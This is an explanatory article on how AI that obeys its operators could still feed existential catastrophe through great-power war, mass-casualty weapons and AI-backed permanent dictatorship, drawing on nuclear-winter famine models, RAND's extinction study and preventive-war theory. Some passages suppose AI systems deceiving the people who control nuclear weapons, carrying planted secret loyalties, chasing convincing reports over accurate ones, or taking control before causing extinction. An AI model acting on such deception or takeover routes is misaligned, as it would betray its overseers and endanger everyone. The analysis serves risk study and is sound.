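# How AI could contribute to existential catastrophe without being misaligned: great-power war, terrorism and permanent rule by one actor

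## What counts as an AI-caused existential catastrophe if the AI does what it is told?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or permanently ruins it. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove is another. Researchers have studied how such events might happen for roughly two decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of their main concerns. Most of the writing on AI is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and operators did not intend. A smaller body of work covers what could go wrong even if every AI did what its operator wanted.

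Three routes recur in that work. AI could provoke or worsen a war between great powers, most of which have nuclear weapons. It could help terrorists or governments make weapons that kill enormous numbers of people. Or it could let a ruler or small group take power and keep it, because obedient machines would replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders.

The AI does not act against its makers in any of these scenarios, so it is fair to ask why the result should be blamed on AI rather than on nuclear weapons, disease or tyranny. The answer depends on the definitions of a few terms, and people who work on the subject do not all define them the same way.

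### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he counted as existential any threat of premature extinction for intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to what that life could become. He sorted the outcomes by their relation to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly get:

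- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it, for instance after a collapse with no recovery.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is bad beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a simpler scheme, in which an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. In a dystopia, civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord also divides dystopias by whether nobody, some people or nearly everybody wants them, and calls a regime that one faction imposes on the rest an "enforced" dystopia. This is the kind that is easiest to imagine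 obedient AI leading to.

Bostrom's and Ord's schemes mostly agree on war and weapons, which would end in extinction or in a collapse without recovery. They differ on permanent dictatorship. Ord classes it as a dystopia, while Bostrom distinguishes a regime that freezes technology for good (stagnation) from one that masters every technology and uses it for oppression (flawed realisation).

Why not keep to extinction, which is at least easy to recognise? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that an extinction-only definition leaves out outcomes that seem similarly bad, and a permanent totalitarian regime built on advanced technology is one of her examples. Her repair is to treat extinction as a yardstick: an event qualifies if it destroys a large fraction of the value that immediate extinction would destroy. That raises a difficulty about permanence. Shortly after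 an AI-backed takeover, an observer could not know whether the regime would last ten years or ten million, so on a definition in terms of the value actually lost, nobody could yet say whether a catastrophe had happened. Greaves therefore prefers expected value, meaning the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\big)$$

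Here $V$ is the value of the future and $p$ is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports. The term $p_C$ is what those probabilities become if we suppose that $C$ happens, and $p_X$ is the same for $X$, humanity's immediate and painless extinction. The threshold $\alpha$ is a "large fraction", and Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 60% chance of lasting forever, that permanent rule would be as bad as extinction, and that temporary rule would do no lasting harm. The expected loss is then 60% of the loss from extinction, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

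"On the supposition that" can be read in two ways, which Greaves illustrates with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes it irremovable, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably hopes to win. Suppose the public later discovers the truth. The discovery is a catastrophe if one treats $C$ as news and updates on it, because the news is terrible, but not if one asks only what $C$ would cause, since the future was already lost at the takeover. Greaves leans towards the causal reading, though she says the choice makes little practical difference. As the example shows, a peculiarity of the dictatorship route is that the point of no return could pass without most people being able to tell.

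All these definitions depend on some view of what makes a future valuable, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that such definitions import the values of a small group of scholars. The objection is strongest against including dystopia, because extinction is easy to recognise, but "a drastic loss of potential" has no meaning until someone specifies what the potential is for. Limiting the definition to extinction would not make it neutral either. Greaves points out that some people doubt extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, because of their views about population ethics or the harm humans do to animals, and that even they would probably count a totalitarian takeover enforced by technology as a catastrophe.

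### What alignment settles, and what it leaves open

The word "aligned" has a narrow technical sense that is easy to mistake for "good". *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted and was only wrong about what that was. He admits that "trying" and "what the operator wants" are both imprecise when applied to machines.

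The definition doesn't restrict what the operator may want. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described an aligned system as one that is trying to do what "we" want, which leaves open who "we" are. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines alignment as a match between an AI's goals and the goals of some group $A$, the "alignment target". If $A$ is a company's board or a general staff, the system can be aligned however badly it frustrates the interests of everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whose argument the paper develops, concluded that fully aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks) would try to do whatever its operators want, including conquest.

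Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the definition alone proves the danger, because if $A$ included every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside to be harmed. They also note that any group able to build such a system has strong incentives to align it with the group's own interests, so somebody would have to work to make $A$ that inclusive.

Today's commercial chatbots fall between these extremes. Their developers train them to be helpful but also to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses to help a would-be poisoner is disobeying its user and obeying its developer. Such refusals are a real obstacle to the user, but much less of one to the developer or to a thief who has copied the model, because either could override them with a small amount of further training.

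Misuse, the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, requires some alignment, because people can't carry out a plan with a system that won't follow it. How much alignment it requires depends on the route to catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match the operator's now, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the operator's goals change. They add that a partly aligned system might suffice for a single catastrophic act. Such a system could perhaps be enough for a terrorist group that wants help with one weapon. The requirement is far stricter for a dictator who hands policing and the army to machines, because the machines must keep obeying for decades, through changes of policy and perhaps of ruler.

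### Was AI the cause?

An AI can do exactly as its operator wishes in a world that is heading for disaster anyway, so something has to separate the disasters that are due to AI from the rest. The most explicit attempt comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category; 75 replied. Three of the scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. The other two were these:

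- **War:** developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, and the war causes an existential catastrophe that would not have occurred without those developments. The proximate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. The category leaves out misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI.

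The exclusion keeps the two categories from overlapping, but it leaves an odd mix of cases in "misuse". The category includes a terrorist's engineered plague, a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, and the catastrophic use of AI in a war that would have broken out anyway.

The survey's general test for "due to AI" was broader than either scenario. A catastrophe counted if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. When the results appeared online, a reader raised a difficult case in which nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. The reader asked whether this catastrophe would be due to AI, given that an aligned AGI would have prevented the war.

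Such a catastrophe counts as AI-caused under the literal wording of the test, because different decisions about AI would have averted it. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but conceded that respondents might not have read the question that way. One respondent recalled being unsure. Another critic objected that the test combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, although the remedies are opposite. The authors answered that they were asking what might go wrong, not what anyone should do about it.

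That answer is fair for a survey, but the critics have the stronger argument about causes. On the broad test, an asteroid strike would count as an AI catastrophe if better telescope software could have given warning in time. The problem is the test's baseline, which is the best world that AI policy could have produced. The survey's "war" scenario instead uses a world without the developments in AI as its baseline, which excludes the 2050 war because it would have happened anyway. This narrower baseline is the useful one for the three routes. It still includes a war that a state starts to stop its rival from building AGI, even if no AGI exists yet, because the race to build AGI is itself a development in AI.

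The narrower test has a weakness too when it comes to risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely or more severe without directly causing it. Great-power war is a risk factor because even a war that humanity survived could raise the danger from biological weapons or careless AI development. AI may in turn be a risk factor for war. Suppose AI raised the chance of a civilisation-ending war this century from 3% to 4% (invented figures). AI would then account for a quarter of the probability, but after such a war nobody could tell whether it would have happened without AI. Claims about AI as a cause of war are therefore mostly claims about probabilities before the event.

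### Accident, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long divided it into "accident", in which a system behaved in ways nobody intended, and "misuse", in which a person used it unethically, in the clearest cases out of malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They added a "structural" perspective, which focuses on how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent but still disputed account, the railways helped bring on the war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. In this account, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and many of them entered the war defensively.

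Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Better collection and processing of data might let one state track another's missiles and submarines well enough to destroy them. A state that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might involve no AI in the fighting, so asking whether an AI did it would miss AI's part in causing the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen.

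We can tell the kinds of risk apart by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would have removed most of the danger. For mass-casualty weapons it often would, because stopping a group that wants to release a plague prevents that plague. This route is therefore mainly misuse, although the wide spread of dangerous capabilities is structural. The route through war is mainly structural, because a leader who replaces a nervous one often has the same reasons to strike early. Seizing power is misuse because somebody decides to do it, but it is also partly structural. If a technology lets a few people rule without anyone's cooperation, others will still be tempted to use it after the first plotter has gone.

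Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In a discussion of David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter read him as saying that much of the danger lies in negligence, where people run a risk they could have foreseen without wanting the harm. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. A case in Zwetsloot and Dafoe supports both points. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its sensors had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

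### Where the line with misalignment blurs

A similar system in a missile-warning centre might report an attack that is not happening, though its operators want accurate warnings. If it is trying to report accurately and makes a mistake, it is aligned by Christiano's definition, as the assistant with the apples was. If training rewarded it for reports that its superiors found convincing, and it came to pursue convincing reports instead of accurate ones, it is misaligned. The false alarm looks the same in both cases, and after a nuclear war there may be nobody left to determine which had happened.

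If an officer believes the report and orders a launch, the case fits "war" in the survey's wording, because a deliberate human act is the proximate cause. If the system launches on its own authority, the case doesn't fit comfortably under either "war" or "misuse".

Deliberate sabotage also blurs the line between aligned and misaligned AI. A developer might give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Such a model is aligned with the person who planted the loyalty but misaligned with the ministry or army that believes it controls the model, so "aligned" has a definite meaning in this case only if we specify with whom. Christiano also notes that an aligned AI may build an unaligned one by mistake, so an unaligned AI could complete a catastrophe that a ruler began.

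In outline, leaving those mixed cases aside, the three routes run as follows.

| Route | Who acts | What AI supplies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Governments and their armed forces, often from fear | A prize worth fighting over, threats to nuclear forces, less time to decide | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Terrorists, or states with secret weapons programmes | Knowledge and skill that the makers would otherwise lack | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse |
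| Permanent rule by one actor | A ruler, faction, company or state | Obedient labour, surveillance and force in place of human supporters | Unrecoverable dystopia |

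## How bad would a war or pandemic have to be to end humanity's future?

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European states, trade and learning survived it. A worse disaster could make civilisation collapse, leaving survivors without the governments, trade and industry that large populations depend on. Such a disaster would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to human extinction or civilisation never recovered.

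Whether civilisation could recover from a war or pandemic depends on what survives as well as on how many people die. A plague that left farms and power stations intact could kill more people than a nuclear war and still leave a world that was easier to rebuild. Nobody has observed a permanent collapse of civilisation, so estimates of what would cause one come from models, arithmetic and comparisons with smaller disasters.

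### From burning cities to famine

In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that nobody had attacked. Bombs would set cities on fire, and if the fires merged into firestorms, the heat would carry soot high into the atmosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years. No rain falls there, and sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further. The soot would spread around the world and absorb sunlight, which would cool the ground, reduce rainfall and make crops fail. Scientists in the early 1980s called this nuclear winter.

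Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the famine that would follow a nuclear war in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, then entered the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of crops and sea fisheries. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies.

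| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

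In the largest war, the air over the world's croplands cools by up to 14.8°C, and some cooling lasts more than a decade. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Three to four years after the war, the main crops produce around 90% fewer calories.

The last column depends on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain fed to livestock goes to people instead. In their model, each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing. The countries covered had about 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year used for the calculation, and roughly 1.4 billion of them would still have food in the worst case.

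Other assumptions give very different totals. The table lists 2.5 billion people without food in the 47-million-tonne case, but there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. Xia and colleagues doubt that people would share so equally. In 2020, more than 700 million people were undernourished even though the world grew more than enough food for everyone.

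The model also leaves out factors that could lower or raise the toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or greenhouses, and some foods, such as mushrooms, need little or no light. But a war would disrupt supplies of fuel and fertiliser, and radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light could damage harvests further.

### The dispute over soot

Critics of nuclear winter mostly question whether burning cities would send enough soot high enough to cool the planet substantially. Scientists disagree about this, but Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports broad agreement that large amounts of soot at that height would cause such cooling. Xia and colleagues' results cannot settle the disagreement, because they took their soot totals from earlier studies and started their model with the soot already in the stratosphere.

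They cite some evidence that sunlight can heat smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and stayed there for many months. Those fires put at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table involves 250 times as much. The fires support the mechanism, but they don't show how much soot a bombed city would produce.

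Sceptics of nuclear winter include scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Ross thinks their employers' interests have shaped their judgement. If a successful first strike would also starve the attacker, which some researchers call "self-assured destruction", then weapons built for striking first are less useful. Ross also acknowledges that university scientists who warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s had political aims. A conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else check the work, but it isn't evidence about how high the smoke would rise.

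Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate a death toll for any war. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' worst case, partly because the committee assumed that countries would hold back about half of their stockpiles.

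The National Academies committee found several weak points in estimates of how much soot the explosions would put into the atmosphere. Modern buildings contain different materials from the cities that burned in the past, nobody knows well how rubble burns, and the amount of soot that rain would wash out of the rising smoke is a major unknown. The committee judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate to be relatively robust, but little is known about how societies would respond. The uncertainties compound from each step to the next, and the committee concluded that nobody can at present put precise figures on the outcome of a given war.

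At the launch of the study on environmental effects, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible advice for most planning, but anyone asking about extinction has to study the extremes. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

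The dispute over soot matters less for whether humanity would go extinct than for whether civilisation could keep going in most of the world, and so for how much would depend on recovery. If the weapons laboratories are right, a war between great powers could still kill hundreds of millions of people directly. If Xia and colleagues are right, it could kill most of humanity, but more than a billion people would still have food in the second year.

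### What it would take to kill everyone

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, addressed extinction directly. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. Societal collapse did not count for their purposes, and they asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone without asking whether it would try. Vermeer summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

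Nuclear weapons were judged the least plausible means of extinction. The nine nuclear-armed countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer adds that burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison is limited, because a smaller amount of ash might also be enough. Better evidence is that about a billion people would still have food in the worst famine model. The judgment applies only to arsenals of about today's size, and the world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

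The team could not rule out extinction by disease. The difficulty for the attacker is that even a very high death rate leaves a lot of people. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of everyone would leave

$$8{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 820{,}000$$

survivors. Vermeer puts the smallest population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand. To get down to 4,000 people, a plague would have to kill all but about one person in two million, or 99.99995%. The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everybody, and in practice some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. Vermeer's team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. The main obstacle they saw was reaching the people who had isolated themselves.

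Deliberate warming came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length. The attacker would have to run a huge chemical industry for long enough without anyone realising its purpose.

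Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND concluded that none of the three means would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody was trying to cause it. Governments fight wars to win or to survive, and hardly any would set out to end the species. If that conclusion is right, a great-power war is much more likely to threaten humanity's future by wrecking civilisation than by killing everyone.

### When people want the outcome and the AI obeys

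An AI bent on extinction would, according to the study, need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not detect it;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. His team was considering an AI as the attacker, and the requirements would be different for people using an AI that obeys them.

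People who use AI to try to kill everyone supply the objective themselves, so nobody has to build a machine with a murderous goal, deliberately or by accident. This makes the requirement for such a goal easier to meet. Whether anyone wants everyone dead and is competent enough to act on it is a separate question.

Controlling physical systems remains a greater obstacle for a small group than for a government, which already has laboratories, factories and armed forces. A small group might gain access to a laboratory, but it has no nuclear arsenal or chemical industry, and an AI's advice doesn't provide either. Robots could narrow the gap. RAND warns in a separate paper that hostile actors equipped with AI may need only a software update to make millions of robots serve them.

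Human attackers would still have to keep their plans secret, but they would have less persuading to do. They already agree with one another, and an obedient AI could do work that would otherwise require recruiting specialists, who might inform on them. Outsiders could still see a large project's purchases, buildings and effects on the atmosphere, however loyal its staff were.

The requirement to operate without maintainers changes the most, and how it changes depends on the means. In a pandemic, somebody or something would have to keep finding isolated survivors after the electricity had failed. Human attackers could shelter and do this themselves for a time, but they would be survivors too, so extinction would not be complete until they died. Warming would not require anyone to hunt down survivors, because the gases would keep heating the planet after their makers were dead. The Sociable's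 list of minimum capabilities for the warming scenario omits survival without maintainers, although its general list for all three scenarios includes it.

Together, these changes help a hostile state more than a terrorist group. An attacker would no longer need an AI with aims of its own, but would still have to reach the last few communities.

### Could control come first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that raises awareness of these dangers, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that a highly capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. It also argued that RAND should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone outright. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a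 country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI, or a team of people led by one, could take control in a similar way and cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

One reader of the post objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed. Another said that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that the critics were unfairly changing it, since being in charge does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The Observatory replied that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as happened in many genocides, and does not need to hurry.

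RAND's defenders are right on the narrow question, because the post names no new weapon. But the Observatory is right that control makes killing easier. Under the occupation that followed the bombing of Rotterdam, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which no bombing raid could have done. A regime that controlled the world could likewise stop threatened communities from isolating themselves, the defence that the RAND team found hardest for a pathogen to overcome.

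The argument gives less reason to expect extinction when the rulers are human, because people who seize power generally want subjects, or at least want to stay alive. Their rule could still become an unrecoverable dystopia.

The Observatory also noticed that the full RAND report is less reassuring than Vermeer's article. According to the report, various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen one day. The report also describes deception of the people who control nuclear weapons as a serious risk, though not one likely to cause extinction.

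### Would the survivors rebuild?

Vermeer's "few thousand" is in line with older rules of thumb from conservation biology. Under one of these, a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long run. The total number of people has to be several times higher, because not everyone has children and some have many more than others. These figures cover only genetics, so a group with enough variety could still die in its first winter if nobody knew how to store food.

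Where the survivors live also matters. If 820,000 people survived a plague through chance resistance, a city of a million would have about 100 of them and a town of 10,000 perhaps one, most of them grieving and surrounded by the dead. If the same number survived because the disease never reached their islands or remote settlements, they would still have their families, their leaders and people who knew how to fish or farm. Isolation offers less protection against nuclear winter, because the cold spreads everywhere. But in Xia and colleagues' model, Australia keeps much more of its food than most countries because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand also suffers less. Both would probably face an influx of refugees.

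In a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. She looked at disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, with differing damage to infrastructure and the climate. She thought direct extinction was unlikely in all of them, because survivors would inherit enough food, tools and fuel to give them time to learn to produce their own. They would also live in many separate groups in different places, and every group would have to fail for humanity to go extinct.

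The argument from many groups is powerful if the groups' fates are independent. Divide 820,000 survivors into 8,200 groups of 100, and give each group a mere 1% chance of lasting. About 82 groups would then be expected to survive, with some 8,000 people among them, and the chance that all 8,200 fail is

$$0.99^{8200} \approx 10^{-36}$$

which is effectively zero. But the groups would share a climate and perhaps a disease. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed all of them together, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. So the real disagreement is about common causes of failure. The RAND authors mention one that would last for generations: a small population is much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow long after the original disaster even if enough people had survived it.

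Humanity could also survive a catastrophe but never recover from it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic that survivors would eventually rebuild industrial society, but he worries that depleted fossil fuels would make this harder. The first industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to dig up, and later generations have burned much of it, so a second would have less to start with. The people rebuilding would still have some advantages, including domesticated crops, scrap metal, books, and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible.

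### Recovery with worse values

A rebuilt civilisation might be rich and technically advanced and still have worse morals than the one it replaced. How worrying this is depends on how much present values are a matter of luck. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not an inevitable result of economic growth and might not have happened without particular campaigners and political circumstances. If he is right, a civilisation that had to start again might not abolish slavery.

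War could also favor harsh institutions. Governments that rationed food and closed their borders might outlast those that did not. The National Academies list restrictions on civil liberties among the possible consequences of nuclear war. Such measures could remain in place after food supplies recovered.

History does not show that disasters reliably make values worse. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and within a few years of its end governments had founded the United Nations and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Survivors of a nuclear war might likewise become more determined to cooperate. It is hard to know whether values would improve or worsen after a disaster many times larger, particularly if the countries that led those postwar efforts no longer existed.

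Even a moderate effect on values could matter a great deal under Greaves's definition, which compares the expected loss from an event with the expected loss from extinction. Take a war after which civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering, and count the future as worthless if it does not. If the recovered civilisation's future were worth on average 60% of what humanity could otherwise have expected, the loss would be

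$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.46$$

or 46% of the loss from extinction, just below the lower of her two suggested thresholds. If the recovered future were worth only half as much as the original, the loss would be 55%, and the war would count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold although humanity would probably survive and rebuild. The percentages are invented, and no available evidence fixes them even roughly.

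## Could the race for advanced AI start a great-power war?

In the summer of 1914, German generals expected Russia to become too strong for them by about 1917, when it would have finished enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border. Some of them argued that if war was coming anyway, it had better come soon. Historians disagree about how far this fear helped cause the First World War. Political scientists use the term "preventive war" for a war that a state starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

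Advanced AI could give governments a similar reason to fight. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to build AGI and would use it to dominate them, they might decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. American leaders might reason the same way about China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could cause the kind of famine that Xia and colleagues modelled.

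### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

The standard explanation of preventive war comes from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. In a 1995 article, Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, two states that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer a settlement that reflects those chances. He gave three reasons why they might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength and reasons to bluff about it. They may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Or one of them may be unable to make a promise that the other can believe, which is known as a commitment problem.

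Powell later showed how large, rapid shifts in power create commitment problems. A rising state may sincerely promise to stay moderate, but its rival can foresee that once the state is strong, it will have little reason to keep that promise and no higher authority can force it to.

A made-up example with two periods shows how the reasoning works. Two states dispute something worth 1 per period. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, but tomorrow, after its rival has grown, with probability only 0.1. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on, and fighting costs the declining state $c$. On average, war today gives it

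$$0.6 \times 2 - c = 1.2 - c$$

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state needs to offer only enough to make fighting unattractive, which is $0.1 - c$, or nothing at all if $c$ is more than 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most

$$1 + \max(0.1 - c,\ 0)$$

When $c$ is 0.05, war is worth 1.15 to the declining state and peace 1.05, so it attacks. Both sides would do better if the rising state handed over the whole prize today and 0.2 of it tomorrow, because each would get what it could expect from a war without the cost of fighting. But tomorrow an offer of 0.05 would be enough to keep the peace, so nobody would believe a promise of 0.2.

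Now suppose the war would be nuclear, and set $c$ to 0.5. War is worth 0.7 and peace is worth 1, so the declining state stays at peace even though it expects to lose everything tomorrow. It would prefer war only if $c$ were below 0.2. A real nuclear war could easily destroy more than the whole prize is worth, which is the main reason to think that great powers would accept a great deal of decline before starting one.

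The speed of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace at the lower cost would be worth 1.45 and the state would have no reason to attack. Certainty matters too. If the rival's new technology failed, the declining state's chance of winning would stay at 0.6. With $c$ at 0.05, attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the declining state is more than 80% sure that the technology will work.

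AGI could make the commitment problem unusually bad, because a country that gained overwhelming power from it would face none of the usual international pressure to keep its promises. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests a way to address this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. The United States could give its AI systems rules that forbid them from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need a way to verify that the systems had these rules.

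The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that if new technology favoured attackers, even a state with a clear lead might attack a rival to stop it from developing something destructive. And if a state expected a rival to become able to destroy its nuclear forces, it might start a war before that happened.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), applied this theory to AGI in detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

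The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables that the RAND researchers think matter most:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
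- what each of them would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to adopt it will gain a lasting lead. The danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because countries that are behind have time to catch up.

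The country with a monopoly on AGI would be the likelier attacker, even though it is already ahead, because it would know what AGI could do while a country without it would be guessing. If AGI had improved its weapons, it might also suffer fewer losses in an attack. The nearest historical case is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people proposed using or threatening to use them before the Soviet Union had its own. American leaders did not do so, but they also did not believe that a Soviet bomb would put them permanently at Moscow's mercy. Some leaders might believe that about a rival's AGI.

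Clark suggests that explaining powerful AI to government leaders could be dangerous if those who believe in it are more likely to start wars over it. But keeping quiet would be a poor solution, because a government that learned late about a rival's progress might have less time to think and fewer options. Politicians have also already heard the idea. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AGI might lead to the sudden emergence of "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

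### How much would the first country gain?

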